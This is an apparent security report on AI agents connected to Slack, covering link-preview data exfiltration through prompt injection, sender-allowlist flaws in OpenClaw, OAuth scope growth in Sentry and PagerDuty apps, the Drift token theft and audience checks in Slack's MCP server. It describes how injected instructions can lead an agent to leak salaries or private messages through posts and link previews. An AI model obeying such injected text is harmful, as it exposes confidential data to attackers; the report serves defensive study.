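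The package had more than 14,000 downloads a week, and Rehberger estimated from this that there could be tens of thousands of vulnerable installations. The estimate is rough because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, while a company may download it once and share it among many employees. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* lists all default deployments as affected.

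VulnCheck, a security company, issued the flaw's identifier in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) then published its entry, *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* (2025), on 2 July 2025. The entry describes the leak as "zero-click" and gives VulnCheck's severity score of 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. NVD has not added its own score. Rehberger scored the flaw 7.5, or high.

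Rehberger also asked four AI chatbots for a score. ChatGPT answered 9.1, Grok 9.3 and Gemini 8.7, while Claude returned an error. ChatGPT and Grok chose the same values for the main scoring formula, but those values actually produce 8.6. That result is based on the assumption that the harm spreads beyond the vulnerable component to other systems. Without it, the formula gives 7.5, the same as Rehberger's score.

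VulnCheck used a newer version of the scoring system and assumed that an attacker could seriously alter and disrupt other systems as well as read data. A stolen API key might make that possible, but Rehberger demonstrated only data theft, so the critical rating is based on a worse outcome than either demonstration showed. The severity for a particular company depends mostly on what else the agent can read and whether outsiders can put text where the agent will read it.

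### A setting instead of a scope

Rehberger's patch adds two settings to the server's functions for posting and replying. `unfurl_links: false` turns off previews of ordinary links, and `unfurl_media: false` does the same for media such as images. After the change, Slack no longer fetched the links in Rehberger's test.

An administrator can't require these two settings through OAuth. The `chat:write` scope lets an app post, but the app sends the settings with each message, and Slack has no scope for posting without link previews. An administrator who approves `chat:write` therefore has to trust the developer to include the settings every time.

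Scopes are also a poor fit because they describe what the app may do, and the app never contacts the attacker's server. Slack contacts it, using an address the app supplied. The runtime check doesn't help either, because it tests whether the app may post in the channel but doesn't examine the message's contents.

Slack could make previews a separate permission. It already has an add-on scope of this kind, `chat:write.public`. An app without the preview scope could still post links, and Slack would leave them as plain text. But administrators would have one more permission to understand, and existing apps would lose their previews until someone approved the new scope.

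For now, the tool server's code is a better place for the settings than the model's instructions. If the developer hardcodes both values in the posting function so the model can't change them, an injected instruction can't turn previews back on. This protects only messages sent through that function, so if the agent has a second tool for posting to Slack, that tool needs the same change.

Turning previews off doesn't remove the link, so a colleague may still click it. Rehberger suggested adding an allowlist of web domains to the server, mainly so companies could keep previews for sites they trust. If the server also rejected links to any other domain, as Slack advises, it would stop clicks from leaking the data. The list would have to exclude sites whose request logs strangers can read, and the server would block some useful links.

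### A public test of agents and messaging apps

In February 2026, PromptArmor invited people to test whether their own combinations of agent and messaging app had the same weakness. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* describes a website that logged each preview request and any data in the requested address. The site could often identify the messaging platform from the program that made the request, such as Slack's or Telegram's preview bot, but it could not identify the agent that had written the link. Participants named the agent when they claimed their entries in the log, and they could also report combinations that had produced no preview.

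PromptArmor reported that OpenClaw on Telegram was exposed by default. Users could prevent the leak by setting `linkPreview` to false in OpenClaw's configuration file, and PromptArmor reported that the test site received no data after this change.

Later, that setting did not cover every reply. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the notes for an August 2026 release, lists a fix so that disabling previews also works for streamed Telegram replies, which appear while the model is still writing them. Some users who followed PromptArmor's advice may therefore have remained exposed until they updated.

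PromptArmor also charted the combinations that participants reported most often, and suspected that many other agents had the same problem. The evidence for OpenClaw on Telegram is good because anyone could repeat the test with the setting on and off. The charts are weaker evidence. Participants were self-selected, so a popular agent could top the list just because more people tested it. They might also have attributed a request to the wrong agent, and a link that a person pasted into a chat would produce the same log entry as one from a model. PromptArmor had no count of all the attempts, so nobody can estimate from the charts how often a given combination leaks.

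A report that no preview appeared is also hard to interpret, because the messaging app may not support previews, the participant may have turned them off, or the agent may have altered the link. The test measured only whether a link from an agent was fetched, not how easily an attacker could make the agent write one. An exposed combination might therefore be safer than the chart suggests if its model resists injection.

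PromptArmor wants messaging platforms to let people control previews for each chat or channel, so that a company could create channels that are safe for language models. This would solve the problem of the missing scope, since the channel's owner could turn previews off without relying on every app that posts there.

Some agent developers have changed the defaults instead. OpenClaw's *Slack* documentation now lists false as the default for previews of ordinary links, so an operator who wants them has to turn them on. It lists no such default for media previews, which have a separate setting, so a cautious operator should turn those off explicitly.

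### A missing check on who could instruct the agent

OpenClaw also had a flaw in its own access checks, which VulnCheck recorded as CVE-2026-100575. Besides its list of channels, OpenClaw lets operators set a sender allowlist, which names the people whose messages the agent will act on. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026), which reproduces the official record, describes a "missing authorization vulnerability in multi-person direct messages", which are private group conversations in Slack. In versions before 2026.8.1, a participant missing from the sender allowlist could still trigger the agent and reach tools and data meant for approved users.

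The flaw was therefore a missing authorization check on the sender. The flaw did not give the app a new Slack scope or let it into a conversation it hadn't joined.

Suppose an agent can look up salaries, and the finance director is the only person on its sender allowlist. The director starts a group conversation with the agent and a contractor, and the contractor asks what a colleague earns. Slack delivers the question to the agent's app because the app is in the conversation. An affected version of OpenClaw passes the question to the model without checking whether the contractor is on the allowlist, and the agent answers where the contractor can read it. The contractor doesn't need prompt injection because the agent treats the question as a legitimate request.

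Slack could not have caught this because it records who belongs to the conversation, but not which of them the company wants the agent to obey. That check exists only in the agent's software. The channel allowlist might not have helped either, since the director might have approved that conversation for their own use of the agent.

Slack's membership check limited the flaw. According to OpenClaw, mentioning the app in an existing group conversation doesn't add it. The app receives a group conversation's messages only if someone included it at the start or if it opened the conversation itself. OpenClaw's settings can narrow this access but not extend it. The software now ignores group conversations unless an operator enables them. If the affected versions had the same default, only companies that had changed it were exposed.

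VulnCheck gave the flaw a score of 8.7 because an attacker needed only an ordinary account and no help from a victim. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) announced the fixed version on 30 August as the largest update in the project's history, with more than 16,000 changes from contributors. The entry for the flaw appeared on 26 September 2026, nearly four weeks later. A company that was slow to install such a large update would have stayed vulnerable during those weeks, with no public warning about this flaw.

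### Why checks in agent software get missed

A chat message can reach an agent by many routes, and the developer has to check the sender on each one. OpenClaw had missed other routes earlier in the year. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.26* describes a flaw in how OpenClaw handled notices that someone had edited or deleted a message, or had copied a thread reply to the main channel. The code for these notices was separate from the code for ordinary messages and didn't apply the sender lists. On Discord, slash commands skipped the allowlist for group conversations until version 2026.3.31, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41348* (2026).

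Text can also reach the model as background. GCVE's *GHSA-QM77-8QJP-4VCM* (2026) explains that when an approved person replied in a Slack thread, OpenClaw gave the model the earlier messages as context, including those from people not on the sender allowlist. Someone who couldn't trigger the agent could therefore post text in a thread and wait for an approved colleague to reply. An allowlist that checks only who triggered the agent is little protection against this kind of prompt injection. Version 2026.4.2 began filtering the thread's history too, which also hides part of the discussion from the model.

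A check on every route still fails if it misidentifies the sender. OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026) reports that entries in OpenClaw's sender allowlist could match display names. Someone able to change their Slack display name could pass the check by taking an approved colleague's name. OpenClaw now matches IDs by default, and the option that restores name matching has the prefix "dangerously".

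These flaws all break Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of complete mediation. Slack can check membership in one place because every request for a channel's messages goes through its servers. An agent's developer has to check permissions consistently across messages, edits, commands, buttons and background text, often for several chat platforms. The August release also fixed Slack file downloads from outside the requested conversation and message reads that could fall back to the wrong conversation. These fixes suggest that read lists in agent code are also hard to enforce consistently.

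OpenClaw's developers don't present these checks as a barrier between people who distrust each other. CVELogic's *OpenClaw* reprints their advisory about another flaw, which let clicks on Slack buttons skip the sender check. The advisory recommends running a separate gateway, the OpenClaw program that connects chat accounts to agents, for each group of users who trust one another. In the salary example, contractors would use an agent on another gateway, without access to payroll, so a missed check there could not reveal anyone's pay. The director would still have to keep the finance agent out of conversations with contractors.

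## Sentry and PagerDuty add AI features to existing Slack apps: shared or separate identities

A company that hosts OpenClaw itself can run a separate gateway for each group of users, while one that buys a finished app gets whatever separation the vendor built in. Sentry, whose software tracks errors in its customers' programs, and PagerDuty, which alerts on-call staff to technical incidents, each had a Slack app for notifications and later added an AI agent to it. Nothing suggests that either company leaked data by doing so. Both publish the permissions they request and their reasons, so readers can see how an app's permissions grow.

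### How the grants grew

PagerDuty originally put its AI assistant, then named PagerDuty Copilot, in a second Slack app. According to PagerDuty's guide from that period, Copilot had its own authorization step and its own bot, which had to join an incident's channel, read the history and post there. An administrator could disconnect Copilot separately, and the bot then left its channels.

In February 2025, PagerDuty gave its main Slack app the permissions to run the assistant, which it had renamed PagerDuty Advance, and told customers they could uninstall the second app. PagerDuty's *Slack Permission Changelog* lists this change and three others.

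| Date | Scopes added | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 22 November 2024 | `bookmarks:write` | Adding bookmarks to a channel automatically |
| 3 February 2025 | `channels:history`, `groups:history`, `reactions:read`, `reactions:write` (all optional) | Running the AI assistant in the main app, and importing conversations for reviews after an incident |
| 10 March 2025 | `assistant:write`, `im:history` | Talking to the app in direct messages and in Slack's assistant panel |
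| 2 December 2025 | `files:read` (optional) | Analysing files that people share in Slack |

PagerDuty's *Slack Integration Guide* now lists 21 standard bot scopes and five optional ones. If the changelog is complete and PagerDuty removed no scopes, the grant grew from 18 scopes to as many as 26 in just over a year.

The March additions are standard, although `assistant:write` is useful only to customers who have Advance. PagerDuty (2025) announced that month that an administrator had to reauthorize the Slack integration before existing customers could get the new assistant panel.

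Sentry updated its Slack app in 2026 for Seer, its AI agent. The new required permissions let people mention the bot and talk to it in direct messages. Sentry says the app will keep working as before for existing customers who decline them. However, customers who uninstall the app must grant them to reinstall it. A new customer who wants only error alerts must therefore also approve `im:history`, which lets the bot read its direct messages.

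Vendors also combine apps for reasons other than AI. Grafana, which makes monitoring software, merged its two Slack apps, one for on-call alerts and one for incident management, to simplify customers' work. Customers moving from the on-call app had to approve five more permissions. Removing the merged app from one product also removes it from the other.

### What works without the optional scopes

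Sentry made `channels:history` and `groups:history` optional, so a company can use the agent without letting it read channels. Without these scopes, the agent answers only from the message that mentions it. PagerDuty's notifications and incident commands also work without its optional scopes.

| App | Optional scope | What the company gives up by declining |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry | `channels:history` | The agent's use of the rest of a public-channel thread |
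| Sentry | `groups:history` | The same in private channels |
| PagerDuty | `channels:history` | Public-channel messages in AI summaries and post-incident reviews |
| PagerDuty | `groups:history` | Private-channel messages in the same two features |
| PagerDuty | `reactions:read` | Emoji reactions on messages imported for reviews |
| PagerDuty | `reactions:write` | An emoji from the app to show that it has received a request |
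| PagerDuty | `files:read` | Analysis of shared files |

For Sentry, the loss is mostly convenience. An employee who asks the agent about an error halfway through a discussion has to repeat the relevant facts in the question. This takes longer, but it lets the employee decide what the agent reads.

PagerDuty's choices are less separate than they appear in the table. One setting, "Chat messages", requests `channels:history` and both reaction scopes together, so a company that wants the app to acknowledge requests with an emoji must also let it read public channels.

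### Accepted for one feature, held by the whole app

Slack added optional scopes to its own consent screen in March 2026 (Slack, *Optional scopes have landed*, 2026). Administrators can decide in advance which optional scopes their users may grant. Approving an app still approves all its required scopes (Hernandez, *Give users the power to choose*).

The app's code should hide a feature if the company has declined the scope it needs. But when the company accepts a scope for one feature, Slack doesn't stop the app's other features from using it, because they all share one bot token. In PagerDuty's app, for example, both the AI summaries and Jeli, a product for analysing past incidents, use `channels:history`. A company that accepts the scope to get better summaries also gives the token permission to import conversations into Jeli.

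A new scope can also change what an old one allows. PagerDuty's standard list includes `channels:join`, which PagerDuty says it needs to join public channels after they are created. Once a company also accepts `channels:history`, the token can join and read any public channel without an invitation, though PagerDuty's stated uses are much narrower. Sentry doesn't request `channels:join`, so adding its bot only to suitable channels, as Sentry advises, limits what the bot can read.

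Withdrawing consent later is harder than refusing it, because the company has to revoke the whole token. Slack then removes the bot from the workspace, along with its incoming webhooks and usually its slash commands. In an earlier version of its changelog, PagerDuty told new customers that they could opt out of the February 2025 scopes immediately by turning off a setting. In the current version, it tells them to contact support and revoke the token, which also disconnects the app from private channels. Turning off a setting may stop PagerDuty's software from using a permission, but the permission stays on the token.

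A company loses little by initially refusing the scopes in an app update. If an administrator rejects them, people can keep using the installed version, according to Slack's *Manage app requests for your workspace*.

### Rating scopes one at a time

Slack advises companies to write a policy that sorts scopes by risk. Kemple proposes three tiers: "always allowed" for scopes such as `commands` and `chat:write`, "requires approval" for more sensitive ones such as `channels:history` and `users:read`, and "restricted" for powerful ones such as `admin`. Slack's *Configure automations for app approval* describes how administrators can also rate each scope as low, medium or high risk and have Slack approve or reject requests automatically.

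The tiers catch some bad combinations. An app that requests `channels:history` and `chat:write` can move text from one channel to another, and requesting `channels:history` is enough to trigger human review. But the rating draws the reviewer's attention to the app's ability to read messages, when the danger may come from what it can do with the text afterwards. PagerDuty's 26 scopes form 325 pairs, too many to examine one by one.

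The advice works less well when an agent gets its confidential data from outside Slack. If an agent can query the payroll database and its only Slack scope is `chat:write`, the company would approve it automatically under Kemple's tiers. Yet an injected instruction could make the agent post salaries in a channel or leak them through a link preview. A rating of Slack scopes doesn't account for payroll access, so it can treat `chat:write` as low-risk even when the app has confidential data to post.

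Slack's *Guide to automation rules for app approval* shows that rules compare an app's scopes with a whole rating list and can't name a particular pair of scopes. Administrators could probably work around this by putting every scope for reading messages in the high-risk list and every scope for posting in the medium-risk list, then sending any app with scopes from both lists to a reviewer. But the company would have to give up ordinary risk ratings, because the lists would record what a scope does instead of how dangerous it is.

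The order of the rules matters too, because Slack applies the first one that matches. One of Slack's example rules approves any app the company has approved before. If that rule came first, it could apparently approve an app's later request for `groups:history` without anyone reviewing it. A company that wants to control how apps' permissions grow should put its scope rules above that one.

### Sentry's scopes in one app and in two

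Instead of expanding one Slack app's permissions as it gains features, a vendor could offer a separate app for each feature. Sentry doesn't offer this choice, but it gives a purpose for each of its 15 bot scopes. The division below is a rough estimate, based on those purposes, of how the scopes would divide between an app for alerts and an app for the agent.

| Who would need it | Scopes |
|---|---|
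| Alerts app only | `channels:read`, `groups:read`, `chat:write.customize`, `chat:write.public`, `links:read`, `links:write` |
| Agent app only | `app_mentions:read`, `im:read`, `im:history`, `channels:history`, `groups:history` |
| Both apps | `chat:write`, `commands`, `team:read`, `users:read` |

The alerts app would have ten scopes and the agent app nine. Administrators would have to approve 19 scopes instead of 15, but neither app could both read channel messages and post in public channels it hadn't joined.

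Suppose a company has 400 public channels, sends alerts to 12 private ones, and wants to talk to the agent in three of those private channels.

| | One shared app | Alerts app | Agent app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private channels joined | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Private channels it can read | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Public channels it can post in without joining | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| What its log entries cover | Both features | Alerts | The agent |
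| What stops when the company revokes its token | Both features | Alerts | The agent |

Channel membership makes the biggest difference. If the security team invites the shared app into its private channel to receive alerts, and the company has granted `groups:history`, the agent's token can also read the team's discussion. With two apps, the team would invite only the alerts app, which can't read messages. Sentry's agent responds only when someone mentions it and takes its context from that thread. But Sentry's code sets this limit, and Slack would still let the token read any of the 12 channels.

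The shared token allows text to move from any of the 12 private channels to any of the 400 public ones, a total of 4,800 possible flows. The agent app would have none of these until someone added it to a public channel. Both designs still allow flows through direct messages, because Slack did not restrict whom an app could message when Chen and colleagues tested it.

Separate logs would help after an incident. If the shared app read a private channel, an investigator would have to ask Sentry which feature made the request. If a separate alerts app tried this, Slack would refuse, and the attempt would suggest that something was wrong. The company could also revoke the agent's token during an investigation and continue to receive alerts.

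### What separate apps cost

PagerDuty's customers had to install the main app, then authorize Copilot separately and select the same workspace again. Some features worked only if both apps were connected. Employees had to know to send questions to `@PagerDuty Copilot`, while notifications came from another bot.

Separate apps also make more work for the vendor, which must maintain two app configurations and two sets of credentials, and take both apps through Slack's Marketplace review. Sentry would have to link each employee's account to both apps. It would also need a second command name, because the two apps would clash over `/sentry`. If a vendor gave each of ten features its own app, a customer might have to read ten approval requests.

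Atlassian compromises by offering one Slack app for Jira, which tracks tasks, and another for Confluence, which stores documents, each with several features. Jira's app uses `channels:history` to help suggest who should take on a task, create tasks from discussions and sync Slack threads with Jira. Atlassian's *Slack apps scopes reference* lists the features that depend on each scope, so customers who create their own version of the app can see what will stop working if they remove one.

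However, some of Atlassian's explanations are puzzling. It lists `channels:history` in the Confluence app for posting notifications, although `chat:write` is the scope for posting. It lists `groups:history` for detecting Confluence links in private channels, although the app also has `links:read`. There may be technical reasons, but an administrator can't tell from the published explanation whether the broader scopes are necessary.

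A developer can easily make one app look like several. With the `chat:write.customize` scope, OpenClaw can post under each agent's own name and icon. Employees may see a "Finance" bot and a "Help desk" bot, but both use the same app's permissions and channel memberships. To find out how many separate identities exist, an administrator should count installed apps rather than the names in messages.

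### When separate apps still share data

Separate Slack apps don't keep data apart if they send it to the same place. PagerDuty's earlier design intentionally shared data this way. Its Copilot app read an incident's Slack channel and drafted a status update in PagerDuty's web application, and an employee could edit the draft before sending it. PagerDuty's main app can announce such updates in other Slack channels, so information could move from a channel that Copilot read to one where the main app posted. The employee's review was the safeguard. Slack's permissions couldn't control the transfer between the two apps because it happened on PagerDuty's servers.

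A shared memory has the same effect without any review. Suppose the personnel assistant and the guests' help desk from the earlier example have separate apps but save notes in one database. The assistant saves something from a case file, and the help desk retrieves it while searching for an answer to a guest's question. Slack's permissions don't prevent this because the help desk never requests a personnel message from Slack. To keep the notes separate, the developer would have to give each app its own memory or check who may read each note.

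Apps can also affect each other through a channel they both use. An alert may quote an error message containing text that a visitor typed into a website. If an employee asks the agent about that alert, the agent reads the visitor's text in the thread. Putting alerts in a separate app limits what the agent could do after a prompt injection by this route, but doesn't prevent the injection.

### Dividing access by person or by task

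CodeRabbit, whose AI agent reviews and works on code, divides its access within a single Slack app. CodeRabbit's *Slack permissions* describes three sets of scopes. The first is for the bot. The second lets the agent act as a particular person, and the agent gets it only when that person connects their account. The third only identifies people when they sign in to CodeRabbit's website. Slack enforces part of this division by not letting developers request sign-in scopes together with other user scopes.

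This keeps searches of private messages off the bot token, so the agent can run them only for someone who has agreed, and only on messages that person can see. But the bot token still has scopes for reading the history of public channels, private channels and direct messages, and for posting messages and uploading files. The scopes for acting as a person include private search and posting. If an employee grants them all, an injected instruction could make the agent search the employee's private messages and post the results in the employee's name. CodeRabbit usefully separates what the agent can do as itself from what it can do as an employee, but each set of permissions still covers several features.

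Another approach is to request a new token for each task. Vercel, a cloud hosting company, sells a service for this called Vercel Connect. *The end of credential sprawl for agents* (Zandi, Sabic and Voytenko, 2026) describes how it works. A company registers a connection to a service such as GitHub. When its program needs access, the program authenticates with Vercel and receives a short-lived token. An agent can use a token that only allows reading a repository for one step, then one that only allows opening an issue for the next. On GitHub, the token can be limited to one repository.

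Zandi and colleagues acknowledge that how precisely permissions can be limited depends on the service, and Slack allows much less precision than GitHub. A short-lived Slack bot token would presumably have all the permissions granted to the app. Theft is less likely because the program no longer has to store a permanent Slack token. However, while the short-lived token is valid, an injected instruction could misuse it just as it could a permanent one.

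A company could combine the two methods by registering a Slack app for each feature and requesting the right app's token at each step. Ordinary code, not the model, would have to choose the token, because an injected instruction could make the model request the one with more access.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

A vendor or credential service that connects to many companies has to store credentials for them, so an attacker who breaks in can reach all those companies. This happened in August 2025 to Drift, an AI website chat agent owned by the sales software firm Salesloft. The attacker stole tokens and used them directly, without prompt injection.

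Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises the investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident response firm. Between March and June 2025, the attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account and downloaded content from several repositories. They then entered the cloud system that ran Drift and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services.

From 8 to 18 August the attacker used these tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the theft, reports that the attacker took records of customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched them for passwords and cloud access keys. On 9 August the attacker also used tokens from another feature, Drift Email, to read a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes.

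Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. This isn't a count of confirmed thefts, and Google's own report gives no total. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Slack tokens were among those stolen, but the data thefts that Google and Salesloft describe involved Salesforce and email, not Slack messages. Salesforce, which owns Slack, disconnected Drift from both Salesforce and Slack on 28 August.

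Several kinds of separation limited the damage. The email tokens gave access only to mailboxes that customers had connected to Drift, and Larsen and colleagues write that the attacker could not have used them to reach other accounts in the same organisation. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, found one exposed email account but no effect on its Salesforce data. Salesloft also kept Drift's systems separate from its main sales product. Mandiant confirmed this and found only limited reconnaissance in the main product. Salesforce disconnected the main product too as a precaution, so customers still lost some service.

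Separate app identities would not have protected tokens stored together. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that Salesloft held its customers' tokens, so a break-in there also exposed the customers' Salesforce data. According to a Google analyst cited in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*, one token stolen from Salesloft gave the attacker access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. If Drift had registered ten apps for ten features and stored all their tokens together, the attacker could have taken the tokens for all ten. To limit this kind of theft, a vendor also has to keep the tokens in separate stores, with different keys and staff access.

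Narrower permissions on each token would have helped even with a shared store. Drift's chatbot turned conversations with website visitors into sales leads, which doesn't obviously require reading every support case. Yet the attacker took case text from Cloudflare, an internet services company, which found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen data. Cloudflare found no suspicious use of them and replaced them all. A Drift token that could create leads but not read cases would not have given the attacker this text, although some customers may have used features that needed access to cases.

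Shorter-lived tokens might have made less difference. The attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce. A token that expired after an hour would have lasted long enough. An attacker inside the vendor's system might also have been able to request new tokens as the old ones expired.

Limiting where a token works could have been more effective. Salesloft told its integration partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of IP addresses, and that they should treat successful connections from any other address as suspect. Slack lets developers restrict the IP addresses from which their app can call its API. A thief who copied a restricted Slack token would have to send requests from the vendor's servers, which is harder, though perhaps not for someone who has already broken into the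 vendor's cloud.

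## Slack's 2026 tool server for AI agents, and filtering by tool

Since February 2026, Slack has run its own tool server, called an MCP server, so a company no longer depends on each vendor to write the code that connects an AI model to Slack. Slack announced the server together with the Real-time Search API, which lets apps search a workspace without keeping copies of its messages. Partners had already been using both for about four months, and The AI Economy (2026), a technology newsletter, reported that more than 50 of them had built bots.

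A company can limit an agent that uses this server by leaving scopes off the token or by withholding some of the server's tools. Scopes mostly separate types of data and tools mostly separate actions, so neither method can replace the other.

### One search scope becomes four

Slack's search method for AI apps used to require a single scope, `search:read`. Slack has split it by type of conversation.

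| Scope | What an app can search | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `search:read.public` | Public channels | Required |
| `search:read.private` | Private channels | Optional, needs the user's consent |
| `search:read.im` | Direct messages | Optional, needs the user's consent |
| `search:read.mpim` | Group direct messages | Optional, needs the user's consent |

An administrator installs the app with the optional scopes. Each user then consents inside Slack and can later withdraw that consent, according to Slack's *search:read.private scope*. Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* gives the example of an administrator who installs an app with only the public and direct message scopes. Users can let that app search their direct messages but not their private channels. A separate scope for files works only in the types of conversation that the app's other scopes cover.

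The split lets an administrator approve searches of public channels without giving access to anyone's private messages. However, the public scope is required, so an agent meant to search only one person's direct messages must also have permission to search public channels, where any member can plant an instruction. The 2024 Slack AI leak depended on mixing public and private messages. A developer can avoid this by naming the conversation types in each request. By default, the search covers only public channels.

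The MCP server offers less choice. Speakeasy's *Slack MCP server*, a catalogue page from a company that sells software for controlling agents' tools, lists `slack_search_public` for public channels and `slack_search_public_and_private` for everything, including direct messages. A filter by tool name therefore can't allow an agent to search private messages without also allowing it to search public channels.

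Slack tells developers of Real-time Search apps not to request the older `search:read` scope, but LiteLLM's *Slack MCP server*, a guide to connecting agents through LiteLLM's gateway, still lists it in its scope table. An administrator who copied that table would lose the benefit of the split.

Slack also ties some searches to a person's request. An app that searches with a bot token must include an action token, a code that Slack sends the app when someone messages or mentions it. According to Slack's *assistant.search.context method*, an app with a user token doesn't need one. Such an app can therefore search when nobody has asked it anything, although Slack's rules forbid searches unrelated to a user's query.

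### Where scopes and tools don't match

The MCP server's tools act with a user token, and Slack lists the scopes each tool needs.

| Tool | Scopes on the user token |
|---|---|
| Search messages | The four search scopes above |
| Read a channel or thread | `channels:history`, `groups:history`, `im:history`, `mpim:history` |
| Send a message | `chat:write` |
| Schedule a message | `chat:write` |
| List a channel's members | `channels:read`, `groups:read`, `mpim:read` |
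| Add an emoji reaction | `reactions:write` |

Sending and scheduling messages share a scope, so an administrator can't use OAuth to permit one and forbid the other. A company might want to allow sending but not scheduling, because a scheduled message can appear hours after anyone last checked on the agent. Chen and colleagues also found that Slack still sent an app's scheduled messages after someone had removed the app.

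On a user token, `chat:write` also lets the agent post wherever the person can, including in a direct message to the chief executive. The scope probably covers more actions than the server has tools for. Slack's *chat:write:user* describes one of the older scopes that `chat:write` replaced. That older scope covered six methods, including ones for editing and deleting messages. The server's tool list includes neither operation, but a thief with the token could probably call those methods directly.

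Filtering by tool can let an agent draft messages without letting it send them, which OAuth can't do. A company could hide the tools for sending and scheduling messages and keep `slack_send_message_draft`, which saves a message to the employee's drafts. The employee would then have to open Slack to send it.

Scopes allow finer control over reading than tool filtering does. An agent uses `slack_read_channel` to read public channels, private channels and direct messages, supplying a person's ID instead of a channel's for direct messages. Hiding the tool would block all of these, while leaving `groups:history`, `im:history` and `mpim:history` off the token would block everything except public channels.

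### Acting as a person instead of a bot

Unlike a shared bot token, a user token limits an agent to what that user can access. A bot in a finance team's private channel might reveal what it reads there to a contractor outside the channel, unless the developer checks who is asking. An agent using the contractor's own token can't read the channel.

But channel invitations don't limit a user token. If the finance director belongs to 60 private channels, an agent using the director's token with the `groups:history` scope can read all 60, even if colleagues would have invited a bot to only two.

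Some tool servers offer both arrangements. *Slack Managed MCP Server*, from the data infrastructure company Redpanda, describes the company's server, where an administrator chooses whether the tools act as the app's bot or as the person who connected an account. Nobody can later change the choice for the same connection settings, so an existing connection can't switch identities. The server also has a `whoami` tool that reports which account it is using.

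Slack's sample app for the MCP server uses a bot token with history scopes for all four types of conversation, and a user token with `chat:write` and `canvases:write` (for shared documents). The app sends the user token to OpenAI with the request and sets approval for tool calls to "never". This is convenient for a demonstration, but a company that copied the code into a working agent would let the model post in an employee's name without asking.

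### When other people can read the answer

An agent that searches with one person's access may post its answer where people without that access can read it. Suppose a personnel manager asks an agent, in a private channel of 20 managers, when a reorganisation will start. The agent searches with the manager's token and finds the date in another private channel, which only four of the 20 can open. When it posts the date, the other 16 read something they could not have opened themselves. This can happen without prompt injection, because the manager is allowed to read the source and post in the managers' channel, so both the search and the post pass Slack's ordinary checks.

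Let M(c) be the members of the channel where the agent replies, and R(m) the people who can read a source message m. The reply gives nobody new access only if

M(c) ⊆ R(m) for every message m used in the answer.

In the example, M(c) has 20 people and R(m) has four, so the reply fails the test. Bhatt and colleagues proposed nearly the same rule for email participants.

Slack applies part of this rule in the Real-time Search API, by limiting the results according to where the app starts the search.

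| Where the search starts | What Slack returns |
|---|---|
| A public channel | Messages from public channels |
| A private channel or group direct message | Messages from that conversation and from public channels |
| A channel shared with another company | Messages from that channel only |

A search that started in the managers' channel would therefore return nothing from the four-person channel, even if the manager had consented to private search. But Slack can apply this limit only if it can identify where the search started. A request with a user token can omit the action token, and the field that names a channel is optional. Slack doesn't explain how it limits a request that includes neither, and its MCP documentation describes no such limit for the server's search tools.

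Guests may also see messages from channels they can't open. Slack bars them from using apps with its AI features, but a guest in a channel can still read an answer that a colleague requested there, even if the answer draws on all public channels.

Slack also doesn't check the audience when the app posts. An app could search from outside Slack with the manager's full access and then post the result in any channel the manager belongs to. Slack's rules prohibit developers from exposing messages "to anyone who would not have access to them in Slack", so the app has to check the audience itself.

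In May, Slack (2026) added a tool that lists a channel's members, which provides one part of such a check. Before posting an answer, ordinary code could compare the destination channel's members with those of each private source channel, and withhold the answer if anyone in the destination was missing from a source. An answer with eight private sources would require nine member lists. The token would also need `groups:read`, which reveals details about private channels. The check covers only the destination's members at that moment, so someone who joins later can still read the answer.

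Glean, which sells workplace search, instead limits replies visible to a whole channel to content that is broadly shared in the organisation, according to its *Enable Public Mode*. From Slack, this means messages in public channels. A user who wants more can request a private answer based on restricted sources, then decide whether to post it. Glean's *Manage permissions and security* says that Glean does not answer in channels with people from outside the organisation, and that administrators can't change this.

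This is simpler than comparing members, but it depends on what counts as broadly shared. Glean writes that public replies never use content that people can open only with a link, but its table of permitted sources includes Dropbox documents shared with "People with the link". A company that relies on Public Mode should check the rule for each source it connects.

Anthropic's Claude agent for Slack normally works in channels under its own accounts, so everyone who asks in a channel gets the same access. Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels* describes a beta feature that also lets Claude use the connected tools, such as email, of the person who asked. Claude first asks that person for permission in a prompt nobody else can see. The person can refuse, approve each result before it appears, or let Claude post directly unless the content "looks sensitive". Claude can't use the connection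 for other people's requests in the same thread.

Reviewing every result is safer than letting software decide which ones are sensitive, because software might treat the date of a reorganisation as harmless. An administrator on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can make review compulsory. Review works only if the reviewer knows who is in the channel, and the prompt could help by listing the people there who don't have access to the sources.

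### Hiding a tool, rejecting a call, restricting its arguments

An MCP tool call passes through several programs, and a company can filter it in more than one of them:

1. The client, which is the application that runs the agent, asks the server for its list of tools.
2. The client gives the model the tools' names and descriptions.
3. The model chooses a tool and fills in its arguments, such as a channel ID and a message.
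4. The client sends the call to the server, sometimes through a gateway that the company controls.
5. The server makes the request to Slack with the token, and Slack applies its own checks.

The client or gateway hides a tool by removing it from the list before the model receives it. Without a description of the tool, the model will rarely try to use it. But if the server still accepts calls to the tool, an injected instruction could get the model to call it by supplying its name, so the client or gateway should also reject any call to a hidden tool.

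Restricting a tool's arguments limits what an agent can use it for. Glama's *Slack MCP Server* describes an independently developed server with posting turned off by default. An operator can turn posting on for all channels or only for those whose IDs they list. This list is a channel allowlist like the one described earlier for Anthropic's archived server, and it can leak through link previews in the same way unless the operator turns the previews off.

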